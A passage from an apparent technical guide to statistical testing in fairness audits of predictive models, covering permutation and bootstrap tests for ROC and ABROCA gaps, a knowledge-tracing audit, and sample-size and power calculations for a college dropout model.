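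Studentizing also makes it safer to say which group the model performs worse for. The plain test can reject because the groups have different spreads, even when the sign of the observed gap is due to chance. With the studentized statistic, the chance of reporting a gap in the wrong direction is at most about 2.5% for a 5% test.

An auditor with large groups could skip the shuffling and compare z with a standard table. The R package pROC does roughly this by default. Its manual page, *Compare two ROC curves*, warns that if both groups have a perfect AUC of 1, the estimated variances are zero and the test always returns p = 1, even with only a few students.

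For measures without a convenient variance formula, DiCiccio and colleagues estimate the variance with the bootstrap. Repeating the bootstrap for every shuffle is slow, since 1,000 shuffles with 1,000 resamples each require a million calculations. In their experiments, they instead divided all the shuffled gaps by the standard deviation of those gaps, and report nearly the same results with a tiny fraction of the computation.

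The last step of their printed algorithm is wrong. It counts the shuffled gaps smaller than the real one, which is the wrong tail, and never divides by the number of shuffles. If the real gap exceeded 990 of 1,000 shuffled gaps, the printed "p-value" would be 990. The correct value is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1,000) = 0.011.

DiCiccio and colleagues also tried a "basic" bootstrap test, which rejected 10.8% of the time, and they recommend permutation tests instead. The comparison is a little unfair because they studentized the permutation test but not the bootstrap. Still, group B had only about 40 positives, and the model missed about four of them. *Permutation tests for experimental data* points out that permutation methods work well in small samples, while the bootstrap's good properties mostly require large ones.

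### Why studentizing doesn't rescue ABROCA

DiCiccio and colleagues present their algorithm as suitable for any measure, but their proof for ROC curves covers only the signed AUC difference, not ABROCA. Studentizing depends on the gap being roughly normal, because a normal distribution centred on zero has only one unknown, its spread, and dividing by the standard error removes it. ABROCA is never negative, and when there is no gap its distribution is skewed and fits no standard family. Dividing by a standard error changes the scale of that distribution but not its shape, which can differ between the real groups and the shuffled ones.

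In *Nonparametric comparison of ROC curves*, Antoch, Prchal and Sarda (2010) studied a related statistic that squares the differences instead of taking their absolute value. When the two ROC curves are equal, its distribution in large samples is a weighted sum of infinitely many squared normal variables. The weights depend on how the scores are distributed, so dividing the statistic by a single number cannot standardize it. Antoch and his colleagues had to estimate the weights from the data and simulate the cut-off.

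The weak null for ABROCA is that the two ROC curves are identical, since otherwise the area between them isn't zero. The curves can be identical even when the groups' scores differ. For example, adding 0.1 to every low-income student's score leaves both curves unchanged. More generally, according to Antoch and colleagues, the curves are equal when the same conversion between the groups' thresholds, such as adding 0.1, works for both the positives and the negatives. A test of whole curves should therefore be unaffected by any such shift, but tests that shuffle the raw scores are affected, even when they shuffle within each outcome.

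### Venkatraman's tests for whole curves

Medical statisticians have had a way around this problem for decades. *A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves* (Venkatraman and Begg, 1996) introduced a permutation test for two diagnostic measures taken on the same patients. *A permutation test to compare receiver operating characteristic curves* (Venkatraman, 2000) extended it to separate groups of people, as in a bias audit. Both tests replace the scores with ranks before shuffling.

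The code in the R package clinfun, *R/roc.perm.test.R*, shows how the version for separate groups works:

1. Take each group separately and go through its students from the lowest score to the highest, keeping a running total. Each dropout adds κ/(number of dropouts in the group), and each stayer adds (1 − κ)/(number of stayers in the group). The total ends at 1 in both groups, and it replaces the student's score.
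2. At each point on this scale, calculate an error rate for each group: κ times the share of dropouts at or below the point, plus (1 − κ) times the share of stayers above it.
3. Measure the area between the two groups' error curves.
4. Shuffle the labels within dropouts and within stayers, and repeat the calculation.

The constant κ acts as a common base rate, by default the base rate of the two groups combined. Suppose each group has 200 students, with 40 dropouts in the first and 160 in the second, so that κ = 0.5. Each dropout then adds 0.0125 in the first group and about 0.003 in the second, which keeps the difference in base rates from distorting the scale.

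Adding 0.1 to every score in a group doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the test. If the two ROC curves are equal, the new scores follow nearly the same distribution in both groups for each outcome, as within-outcome shuffling requires.

The area between the error curves isn't quite ABROCA, but both are zero only when the ROC curves coincide. To test ABROCA itself, an auditor can use the R package that Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and colleagues (2018) describe in *nsROC*. One of its options adds up the absolute distances between the ROC curves and tests the total with Venkatraman's shuffling method on ranked scores. For two groups, this total is ABROCA up to a constant factor.

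In Venkatraman and Begg's simulations, the 1996 permutation test had about the same power as a comparison of AUCs when the ROC curves were parallel, and much more power when they crossed. This somewhat supports the idea behind ABROCA, although the simulations compared pairs of diagnostic tests on the same patients, not two groups of people.

The clinfun code doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator when it calculates the p-value, so it can report p = 0. Clinfun's *Permutation test to compare ROC curve* lists a default of 2,500 shuffles. With that default, a reported zero would be 1/2,501, or about 0.0004, if the 1s were added.

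pROC includes the same test, but its code has two problems when the groups differ in size. As pROC's *R/venkatraman.R* stood in August 2025, it shuffled each student's rank within their group without putting the ranks on a common scale. In a group of 100 the top rank is 100, and in a group of 1,000 it is 1,000, so the shuffle mixes numbers that mean different things. The code also calculates κ by dividing by twice the size of the first group instead of by the combined size. With groups of 100 and 1,000 and base rates of 50%, κ should be 0.5, but it comes out as 2.75 or 0.275, depending on which group the auditor enters first. For groups of equal size, neither problem arises. Since most audits compare a minority with a majority, clinfun is the safer choice.

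A significant result from a whole-curve test shows that the curves differ, but not which group has the higher AUC. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals*, simulated two crossing ROC curves with true AUCs of 0.763 and 0.759, using 100 positives and 100 negatives. Venkatraman's test rejected in 94% of 1,000 simulations. Declaring the curve with the higher observed AUC better after each rejection would have been right in 50% of all simulations and wrong in 44%.

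Gillibert and colleagues found 46 articles that had used the test on real data, and 32 of them misread a significant result as evidence that one AUC was higher. An auditor who needs to know which AUC is higher should also test the studentized AUC difference, and plan both tests in advance.

### A full application: the knowledge-tracing audit

In September 2026, Dang and colleagues published an audit that applies permutation tests to real data on a large scale. Its four models do knowledge tracing, which means predicting a student's next answer from past ones, and the "positive" outcome is a correct answer. DKT uses a recurrent network, DKVMN adds a separate memory, and SAKT and AKT use attention, the mechanism behind modern language models.

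The Eedi data contain 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students, and the Open University data contain 166,875 assessment submissions from 19,822 students. Dang and colleagues kept 20% of the students in each dataset for testing, so no student appeared in both the training and the test data. They compared the largest group with every other group that had at least 20 students and 200 test predictions. To check the whole procedure, they also planted a known bias in synthetic data and confirmed that the audit detected it.

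The Eedi test set has 252,602 answers from students on free school meals, but only 1,702 such students, with an average of 148 answers each. One student's answers resemble one another, because some students are easier to predict than others. Dang and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels among students, so that all of a student's answers moved together. Shuffling single answers would scatter each student's work across both groups, and the shuffled groups would come out too similar. The real gap would then look more unusual than it is. (The same reasoning applies to prompts for a language model that come from one template, which have to move together too.)

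They did shuffle individual answers when they broke AKT's free school meals gap down by mathematical skill. Across 195 skills, the median observed ABROCA was 0.029, compared with 0.018 under shuffling, and the highest for any skill was 0.122. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant gap in 39 skills. They acknowledge that the shuffling ignored the similarity among each student's answers, so they treat 39 as an upper limit.

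Shuffling whole students rules out shuffling within each outcome, because nearly every student has both right and wrong answers. The main tests therefore test the sharp null, and differences in base rates could distort them. For free school meals on Eedi, the distortion is probably small because the two groups' base rates differ by only seven percentage points.

On Eedi, all four models had a significant gap for free school meals, and none of the 200 shuffles reached the observed ABROCA for any model. The Open University results for gender and for living in a deprived area are below, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

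| Model | Gender ABROCA | Interval | p | Deprivation ABROCA | Interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.018 | 0.009 to 0.031 | < 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.746 |
| DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.007 to 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.871 |
| SAKT | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.017 | 0.905 |
| AKT | 0.019 | 0.008 to 0.033 | < 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.017 | 0.910 |

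The models predicted women's results slightly worse than men's. This gender gap is significant for every model before correction for the 44 tests in the main audit, and for all but SAKT after correction.

These results depend heavily on the mark used to define a pass. The Open University's pass mark is 40, but about 96% of submissions reach it, which leaves few negatives for an ROC curve. Dang and colleagues therefore set the mark at 70. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the gender gap wasn't significant for any model. With a mark of 40, both the gender gap and the deprivation gap were significant for all four. A permutation test can't determine which mark is right, and an auditor who tried all three and reported only one could have found a significant gender gap in every model or in none.

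A permutation test also treats the model as fixed. When Dang and colleagues retrained their Open University models from different random starting points, the gender ABROCA changed by up to 0.0034. The p-values in the table therefore apply only to those trained models, and a college that retrains its model every year should repeat the test each time.

### Why a bootstrap interval above zero proves nothing

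The p-values for deprivation run from 0.746 to 0.910, so for every model at least 74% of the random shuffles produced an ABROCA as large as the real one. All eight intervals in the table lie above zero, which could mislead a reader used to ordinary confidence intervals into concluding that all four models are biased against students from deprived areas, or at least treat them differently.

An interval for ABROCA will nearly always exclude zero, whether or not the model is biased. ABROCA is zero only if the two observed ROC curves match exactly, which almost never happens in redrawn samples of students.

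Each deprivation interval also begins at or above the model's own estimate, because redrawing the students adds noise. Each redrawn gap contains the sampling error of the original sample plus a new error of about the same size. Two independent errors of equal size combine into one that is √2 times as large, so if there is no true gap, a redrawn ABROCA will be about 40% larger, on average, than that of a typical sample. The observed deprivation gaps were also smaller than most chance gaps, so nearly every redraw exceeded them.

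Shuffling avoids this because it removes the real gap before measuring the noise, while the bootstrap adds noise to whatever gap is already there.

The bootstrap does work for a signed difference, which can fall on either side of zero. Dang and colleagues used it to test whether AKT, their most accurate model on Eedi, was also the most biased. In each round they resampled the students and calculated both models' ABROCA on the same sample, which cancelled much of the noise. For free school meals, AKT's ABROCA was higher than DKT's by 0.005, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. When they removed the part of AKT that estimates each question's difficulty, its ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018, the same as the other models', and it was no longer more accurate than them.

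The same paired method can also test whether retraining has made a model fairer. On the Open University data, one retraining method cut AKT's gender ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004 but reduced its AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The drop in ABROCA wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.20), because a model that ranks students this badly produces very noisy ROC curves.

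## Calculating the sample size before the audit

An auditor can calculate how many cases an audit needs before collecting any, starting from the smallest gap worth detecting. A formula is enough for a gap in error rates or AUC. ABROCA follows no standard distribution, so the auditor has to simulate the whole audit many times and count how often the test detects the gap.

### What the auditor has to decide

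The calculation needs six inputs, and the auditor should settle them in this order:

1. the smallest gap that matters
2. the significance level, usually 5%
3. the power, usually 80%
4. the model's expected performance in each group
5. each group's share of the cases
6. each group's base rate

The auditor can estimate the performance, shares and base rates from data, and usually sets the significance level and power by convention. But the auditor has to choose the smallest gap that matters by making a judgement about harm, because no formula can determine it.

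Suppose 1,000 low-income students drop out of the college each year. If the model's true positive rate is 0.05 lower for them than for other students, about 50 of them a year miss out on a tutor because of the gap. Whether 50 is too many depends on how much a tutor helps and what else the college offers. Borchers leaves this decision to practitioners and policy-makers, who would have to weigh the stakes and the cost of the intervention. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest looking at how unfair things were before the model was introduced, for example under a hospital's usual standard of care.

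A gap in AUC is harder to judge because AUC doesn't directly measure how often the model makes mistakes, so it helps to convert the gap into a rate. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the college accepts false alarms for 20% of students who stay, a model with an AUC of 0.80 finds 63.6% of dropouts, and one with an AUC of 0.75 finds 54.5%. An AUC gap of 0.05 can mean the model misses about nine more of every 100 dropouts, which most colleges would probably want to know.

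Calculating the sample size from a gap that someone has already observed skips the judgement about how large a gap matters. Singh and colleagues use observed gaps in their worked example, which they say only illustrates the formula. They compare white and Black people in an income model tested on US census survey data. The true positive rates differed by 0.11, and detecting a gap that large takes 1,379 people. The negative predictive value (the share of people with a low predicted income who really have one) differed by only 0.003, and detecting that takes 846,671 people. An auditor who had first decided that a gap of 0.003 was too small to matter would not have needed the second calculation.

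The conventional 5% significance level and 80% power also reflect a judgement about which error is worse. They allow a 20% chance of missing a real gap but only a 5% chance of a false verdict of bias, as if the false verdict were four times as bad. If a missed gap leaves students without help and a false verdict only means some extra checking for the college, an auditor could reasonably want 90% power or more.

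Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the model's expected performance from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. The training data are the riskiest choice because models usually do better on data they have already seen. A higher AUC implies less sampling error, so the auditor would collect too few cases.

### Why the gap must be 2.8 standard errors

A 5% test rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance puts the observed gap above that line in half of all audits and below it in the other half, so the power is only 50%. To get 80%, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the line, because a normally distributed estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 80% of the time. This gives

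smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

To detect a gap of 0.05, the auditor therefore needs a standard error of 0.05/2.80, or about 0.0179. The auditor then estimates how many cases would give a standard error that small. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases.

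### A gap in error rates

For rate gaps, Singh and colleagues put these pieces into one formula. Write s for group A's share of the cases, and v(A) and v(B) for the variance that one case contributes to each group's rate. The total number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [v(A)/s + v(B)/(1 − s)] / (gap − tolerance)²

For a false positive rate, v = rate × (1 − rate)/(1 − base rate). The auditor divides by (1 − base rate) because only stayers count towards a false positive rate. For a true positive rate, the auditor divides by the base rate instead.

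Suppose the college expects false positive rates of 10% in group A and 15% in group B, with a base rate of 30% in both. The tolerance is zero for now. Then

v(A) = 0.10 × 0.90/0.70 = 0.129

v(B) = 0.15 × 0.85/0.70 = 0.182

With equal groups, s = 0.5 and the bracket is 0.129/0.5 + 0.182/0.5 = 0.621. The squared term is 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × 0.621/0.05² = 1,950

That is 975 students in each group, of whom about 683 are stayers. If group B is a minority with 10% of the cases, the bracket becomes 0.129/0.9 + 0.182/0.1 = 1.96, and n rises to about 6,200. The minority's part of the bracket is 1.82, so 93% of the variance comes from the smallest group. (The auditor can lower the total by sampling more of the minority than its natural share.)

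Here is how the answer changes when the college alters one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were in the first calculation:

| Change | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,950 |
| Rates of 10% and 12.5%, a gap of 0.025 | 7,150 |
| Significance level of 1% | 2,900 |
| Power of 90% | 2,610 |
| Rates of 20% and 25% | 3,120 |
| Minority share of 10% | 6,170 |
| Base rate of 60% | 3,410 |

Testing for the same gap in missed dropouts, 10% in one group and 15% in the other, would take about 4,550 students, because only 30% of students are dropouts. The college cares more about this gap, but testing for it takes more than twice as many students.

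The tolerance matters if the college decides in advance that a gap of, say, 0.02 is acceptable and wants to show that the true gap is larger. A true gap of 0.05 is then only 0.03 above the tolerance, and the number of cases needed rises from 1,950 to about 5,400. Singh and colleagues recommend this set-up for external auditors, who want a rejection to mean that the model is unfair. An internal auditor may prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that a rejection means the model is fair.

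Their formula uses 1.96, the cut-off for a two-sided 5% test, but their hypothesis is one-sided because it concerns only whether the gap in one chosen direction exceeds the tolerance. A one-sided 5% test would use 1.645, which would reduce the first calculation from 1,950 cases to about 1,540. With 1.96, their one-sided test is conservative, producing false positives at most 2.5% of the time. The 1.96 cut-off is also right for an auditor who wants to catch a gap in either direction.

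### A gap in AUC

Singh and colleagues leave AUC to future work, but Hanley and McNeil published a method for planning AUC comparisons in 1982, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They wanted to tell radiologists how many patients a comparison of two imaging systems would need. They assumed that each system would be tested on different patients, which matches a bias audit, where each group contains different people.

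For a group with D dropouts, S stayers and an expected AUC of A, the variance of the AUC is

V = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (S − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (D × S)

Q1 is the chance that two random dropouts both outscore one random stayer, and Q2 is the chance that one random dropout outscores two random stayers. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. Hanley and McNeil simplify this by assuming exponential distributions, for which Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The auditor then needs only a guess at the AUC, A, to calculate both.

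For example, an audit might compare AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 in two groups, each with 250 dropouts and 250 stayers, for a total of 1,000 cases.

| Quantity | AUC of 0.80 | AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A(1 − A) | 0.1600 | 0.1875 |
| Q1 − A² | 0.0267 | 0.0375 |
| Q2 − A² | 0.0711 | 0.0804 |
| V | 0.000392 | 0.000473 |

The standard error of the difference is √(0.000392 + 0.000473) = 0.0294. The true gap of 0.05 is therefore 1.70 standard errors, which is 0.26 short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The observed gap will be significant only if sampling error raises it by at least 0.26 standard errors, which happens about 40% of the time.

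For 80% power, the standard error has to fall from 0.0294 to 0.0179. The squared standard error is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the audit needs (0.0294/0.0179)² = 2.7 times as many cases, or about 2,700. Hanley and McNeil's table gives a lower total of 2,260, with 565 positives and 565 negatives for each curve, because they used a one-sided test.

The requirement grows quickly when the data are unbalanced. Suppose 10% of the n cases belong to the minority, whose AUC is 0.75, and the base rate is 10% in both groups. The minority then has 0.01n dropouts and 0.09n stayers, and the majority has 0.09n and 0.81n. In samples this large the variance is almost exactly

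V = (Q2 − A²)/D + (Q1 − A²)/S

which for the two groups gives

minority: 0.0804/0.01n + 0.0375/0.09n = 8.45/n

majority: 0.0711/0.09n + 0.0267/0.81n = 0.82/n

The total variance, 9.28/n, has to equal 0.0179², so n is about 29,000, more than ten times the balanced figure. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from about 290 dropouts in the minority.

The estimate of 29,000 cases is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that this shape hardly affects the standard error, which is right when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives. In that case, if scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the audit would need about 2,640 cases instead of 2,700. But with a base rate of 10%, it would need only about 22,000 instead of 29,000. The exponential shortcut assumes that dropouts' ranks vary more than stayers' ranks, and this assumption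 strongly affects the result when dropouts are rare.

An auditor with pilot data can avoid the assumption. For large samples, V has the same form as the variance that DeLong and colleagues estimate from real scores. Q2 − A² is the variance, across dropouts, of the share of stayers each dropout outscores, and Q1 − A² is the variance, across stayers, of the share of dropouts who outscore each stayer. The auditor can estimate both from the pilot data and put them into the formula.

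For balanced data, the formula agrees well with simulation. *Non Parametric ROC Summary Statistics* (Pardo and Franco-Pereira, 2017) simulated two uncorrelated diagnostic markers with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80, using 80 positives and 80 negatives. The standard AUC test detected the difference in 44% of 1,000 runs, and the formula predicts 46%. Auditors who would rather simulate can use the R package ROCpower or the web app that accompany *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on power analysis for ROC curves.

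The formulas for rates and for AUC assume that the cases are independent. If several cases come from one person or one prompt template, the auditor has to multiply the calculated sample size by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance.

### When the number of cases is fixed

Often the auditor can't choose the sample size, because the college has only so many past students. The same arithmetic then runs backwards. The minimum detectable gap is 2.80 times the standard error that the available cases will produce. For balanced data with one AUC at 0.80, it comes out as follows:

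| Total test cases | Power to detect a gap of 0.05 | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 13% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.085 |
| 2,000 | 67% | 0.059 |
| 2,700 | 80% | 0.050 |
| 22,000 | over 99% | 0.017 |

With 240 students, the college could reliably detect only a drop in AUC from 0.80 to 0.62. Had it calculated this first, it would have known that its audit was very unlikely to settle anything about a gap of 0.05. In *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) describe sk-power, a Python library that uses simulation to estimate minimum detectable effects for evaluations of language technology. They think many evaluations in that field are underpowered.

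The minimum detectable gap is larger than the smallest gap that can reach significance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces "resolution limits", the smallest disparities in a model's predictions that could be statistically significant at each group size. For the college's AUC difference, the equivalent limit would be about 1.96 × 0.06 = 0.12. But an audit would miss a true gap of 0.12 about half the time, so a resolution limit is too optimistic for planning. It is more useful for ruling audits out, because there is no point in running the test if even the largest plausible gap is below the limit.

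Miscounting cases can make the minimum detectable gap badly wrong. A table in *KAISEN* (2026), which covers fairness audits of clinical risk models, lists 73% power to detect a rate gap of 0.05 with 8,000 patients per group, but the same row gives a minimum detectable gap of 0.016. These figures can't both be right for the same 8,000 patients, because a group large enough to detect a gap of 0.016 with 80% power would detect a gap of 0.05 almost every time.

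The most likely explanation is that the power column counts all patients, while the column of minimum detectable gaps treats the same number as a count of positive patients only. The two columns roughly agree if about one patient in twelve is positive. If so, the listed gaps are too small by a factor of more than three for anyone who reads the sample size as a count of all patients. The difference matters in this audit, where the median subgroup had 308 patients.

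### Simulating the ABROCA test

No formula gives the standard error that an ABROCA test would need, so the auditor has to estimate power by brute force. Borchers set out the method for ABROCA. For an audit of an existing model, it comes down to these steps:

1. Choose the number of dropouts and stayers in each group, and a true AUC for each group.
2. Draw the stayers' scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw the dropouts' scores from the same distribution shifted upwards, by 1.19 for an AUC of 0.80, 0.95 for 0.75 or 0.74 for 0.70.
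3. Run the planned permutation test on these made-up students, and record whether p is below 0.05.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The share of runs that reject is the power.
5. If the power is below 80%, go back to step 1 with more students.

The auditor should also run the simulation with equal AUCs. The test should then reject in about 5% of runs. If it rejects much more often, the code has a mistake or the test is unsuitable for these groups.

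With 1,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error is 4 points, which is too large for choosing a sample size. If each run uses 1,000 shuffles, one power estimate takes a million ABROCA calculations. Borchers reports that his code finishes within a few hours.

Step 2 needs care if you write your own code. Taken literally, the algorithm that Borchers and Baker print shifts the scores of one whole group instead of the scores of the positive cases, although their text describes the method correctly. Choi and colleagues' version draws positives and negatives separately within each group and is the better one to copy.

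Borchers ran his simulation for true AUC gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, with between 100 and 2,000 test cases. For balanced data, his results can be set beside the Hanley–McNeil formula:

| True AUC gap | Formula: cases for 80% power | Formula: power at 1,000 cases | Formula: power at 2,000 cases | Borchers: ABROCA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16,000 | 11% | 17% | below 80% at 2,000 cases |
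| 0.05 | 2,700 | 40% | 67% | below 80% at 2,000 cases |
| 0.10 | 730 | 91% | over 99% | at least 80% at 1,000 cases |
| 0.15 | 350 | over 99% | over 99% | at least 80% at 1,000 cases |
| 0.20 | 200 | over 99% | over 99% | at least 80% at 1,000 cases |

The two methods agree wherever they can be compared. Borchers concludes that a gap of 0.05 often takes "well over 2,000" test cases. That is an extrapolation, because he didn't simulate more than 2,000, but the formula's 2,700 supports it. The formula therefore gives a good first estimate of the sample size for an ABROCA audit with balanced data, and an auditor can start the simulation there. The estimate may be slightly too low, because ABROCA includes noise that cancels out in the AUC difference.

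These sample sizes are all numbers of test cases. Borchers notes that researchers in education typically hold out 20% of their data for testing, and that in higher education the test set rarely exceeds 2,000 students. At that split, 2,700 test cases would require a dataset of 13,500. An auditor who tests a finished model on new students doesn't need the other 80%.

### Power when the curves cross

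The true curves never cross in Borchers's simulation, so despite the agreement in the table, his results don't show how many cases it takes to detect a crossing.

Hanley and McNeil had already warned that detecting a difference takes another test when ROC curves cross but have equal areas. Pardo and Franco-Pereira's simulations show how much the choice of test matters. In one case, they set both AUCs to 0.80 but gave one marker's positives twice the standard deviation of the other's. The true ABROCA is about 0.07, and at a false positive rate of 10%, one marker detects 62% of the positives and the other 46%.

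With 80 positives and 80 negatives, the AUC test rejected in 5% of runs when the curves crossed but had equal AUCs, the same rate as if the curves were identical. More cases wouldn't raise that rate, because the test only compares AUCs. A test that Pardo and Franco-Pereira built from the slopes of the curves rejected in 48%. When the curves didn't cross and the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.90, the AUC test rejected in 69% of runs and the slope test in 47%. Pardo and Franco-Pereira were comparing medical markers, but when the markers are uncorrelated, the mathematics is the same as for two separate groups of people.

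Their slope test differs from ABROCA, but biostatisticians have also studied a close equivalent. *Powerful nonparametric statistics to compare k independent ROC curves* (Martínez-Camblor, Carleos and Corral, 2011) proposed three ways to measure the distance between curves from separate samples. In simulations, the new statistics had more power than either Venkatraman's test or the AUC test when neither curve was higher throughout, and did quite well otherwise. One of the three is the nsROC statistic equivalent to ABROCA for two groups, and it is the package's default (R Documentation, *Comparison of k independent ROC curves*).

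Power simulations supported the idea behind ABROCA 14 years before Borchers's study, in a literature that he doesn't cite. There is still no guide to sample sizes for bias audits. The simulations that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026 use the same normal scores and give both groups the same AUC, so they measure false alarms and contain no crossings to detect.

An auditor who expects the ROC curves to cross can estimate the sample size by changing step 2 of the simulation. Group A's dropouts keep a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B's dropouts get a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 2. Both AUCs are then 0.80, and the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 31%. Step 3 should use a test that compares whole curves, such as the ranked shuffling in nsROC.

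Auditors can also draw the simulated students from pilot data, which keeps the real shape of the scores. Borchers and Baker suggest this to make their simulations more realistic. For crossings between ROC curves, though, it works only with a large pilot. In a small one, the observed curves will often cross by chance, and the simulation would then calculate the power to detect a crossing that may not exist.

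## Small groups, rare outcomes and many comparisons

An audit's power depends mainly on how many cases of the rarer outcome the smaller group contains. A test set with thousands of students may hold only a few dozen such cases. An auditor can look for more cases or borrow information from other groups, but both have drawbacks. Testing many groups, or the same model year after year, also raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

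### Twenty dropouts among 2,000 students

Suppose a college tests a dropout prediction model on 2,000 past students, 10% of whom belong to a minority, and 10% of each group dropped out. The test set then has 200 minority students, of whom 20 dropped out. Only those 20 count towards the minority's true positive rate, so each one changes it by 5 percentage points. *KAISEN* likewise gives the number of positives in the smaller group as the effective sample size for the equalized odds difference.

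The AUC also uses the 180 minority students who stayed, but they can't make up for the shortage of dropouts. If the true AUCs are 0.70 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority, and scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the difference is about 0.063. The 20 minority dropouts account for 83% of the variance. Adding 20 more minority dropouts would cut the standard error by about a quarter, while adding any number of majority students would cut it by at most 4%.

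Borchers simulated the effect of imbalance on his ABROCA test, with a true AUC gap of 0.1 and groups and outcomes split either 50/50 or 90/10. Power was adequate when both were balanced. When either was unbalanced it was still low at 2,000 test cases, and it fell furthest when both were. He plots these results without giving figures, but the standard AUC formula gives a rough idea of them for the same kind of scores:

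| Smaller group's share | Base rate | Dropouts in the smaller group | Power to detect a gap of 0.1 with 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 500 | over 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 35% |

By this estimate, an audit of 2,000 cases with one kind of imbalance is just about usable for a gap this large, which is a less pessimistic conclusion than Borchers's. With both kinds, the audit misses the gap about two times in three. The minority's AUC would have to fall to roughly 0.6 for the college to detect the gap reliably.

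Imbalance also affects which gaps an audit reports, because a gap is more likely to be significant when the groups have plenty of data. On *KAISEN*'s synthetic patients, the size of the gap for a characteristic such as income had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases that showed a significant gap. Dividing the gap by the minimum detectable gap for that characteristic raised the correlation to 0.78.

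### Chance gaps in a group of ten

In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, where every gap was due to chance, the smallest group had 10 of the 1,000 students, because some published audits include any group of at least 10. These are the ranges that held the middle 90% of the AUC differences (small group minus large group):

| True AUC | Base rate, small group | Base rate, large group | Middle 90% of differences |
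|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 40% | −0.601 to 0.416 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | −0.388 to 0.275 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | −0.232 to 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 40% | −0.554 to 0.111 |

With a base rate of 10%, a group of 10 has one positive case. The group's AUC is the share of the nine negatives that score below that case, so it can only be 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. Because the AUC cannot exceed 1, the small group can look better by at most about 0.4 when the true AUC is 0.6, and by at most about 0.1 when it is 0.9.

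When the true AUC is 0.9, the small group's measured AUC can be at most 0.1 too high but up to 0.9 too low, so the range is skewed against the small group. Choi and colleagues warn that an auditor is likely to see a negative difference by chance and mistake it for bias. This holds for large differences, but small positive differences are more common. With normal scores, the single positive outscores all nine negatives about 61% of the time, which gives the small group a perfect AUC and makes it look slightly better served. An auditor who tested a perfectly fair model on dozens of such groups would find a perfect AUC in most of them and an alarmingly low one in a few.

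The limits are approximate. Choi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, so the lower limit depends on about five runs. The small group has the same set-up in the last two rows, and the large group's AUC hardly varies, so most of the difference between −0.339 and −0.554 must be due to chance.

### Finding more cases

The obvious remedy is to sample more of the minority than its natural share. Singh and colleagues give the split that needs the fewest cases in total, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation:

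group A's share = √v(A) / (√v(A) + √v(B))

In the earlier example with false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the variances v(A) and v(B) were 0.129 and 0.182. Their square roots are 0.36 and 0.43, so group B should supply 54% of the cases.

| Sampling | Total cases | Cases from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share of 10% | 6,170 | 617 |
| Equal groups | 1,950 | 975 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,940 | 1,050 |

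Neyman allocation hardly improves on equal groups here, but it matters more when base rates differ. For example, if an auditor compares true positive rates of 80% in group A and 75% in group B, and the base rates are 40% in A and 10% in B, Neyman allocation takes 68% of the cases from B.

The last column shows the catch. Oversampling cuts the total by two thirds, but it takes *more* people from the minority. It suits an auditor who pays for each case, for example by querying a commercial model, and has plenty of minority cases to choose from. A college that has already used every minority student on its books gains nothing from it. (Oversampling here means adding real people. In machine learning the word often means duplicating records, which would shrink the calculated standard error without adding any information.)

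Borchers suggests pooling data across sites. By the earlier calculation, detecting an AUC gap of 0.05 at these shares takes about 290 minority dropouts, and the college has 20. Reaching that number would take about 15 colleges of the same size that use the same model, or 15 years of the college's own records if the 20 dropouts are from a single year. Few colleges keep a model that long. Pooling across colleges also measures the overall gap instead of the gap at one college, and the overall gap can be zero if the model works worse for the minority at half of the colleges and better at the rest. The auditor should calculate the gap within each college and then average the gaps, because ROC curves drawn from the combined data also reflect differences between the colleges.

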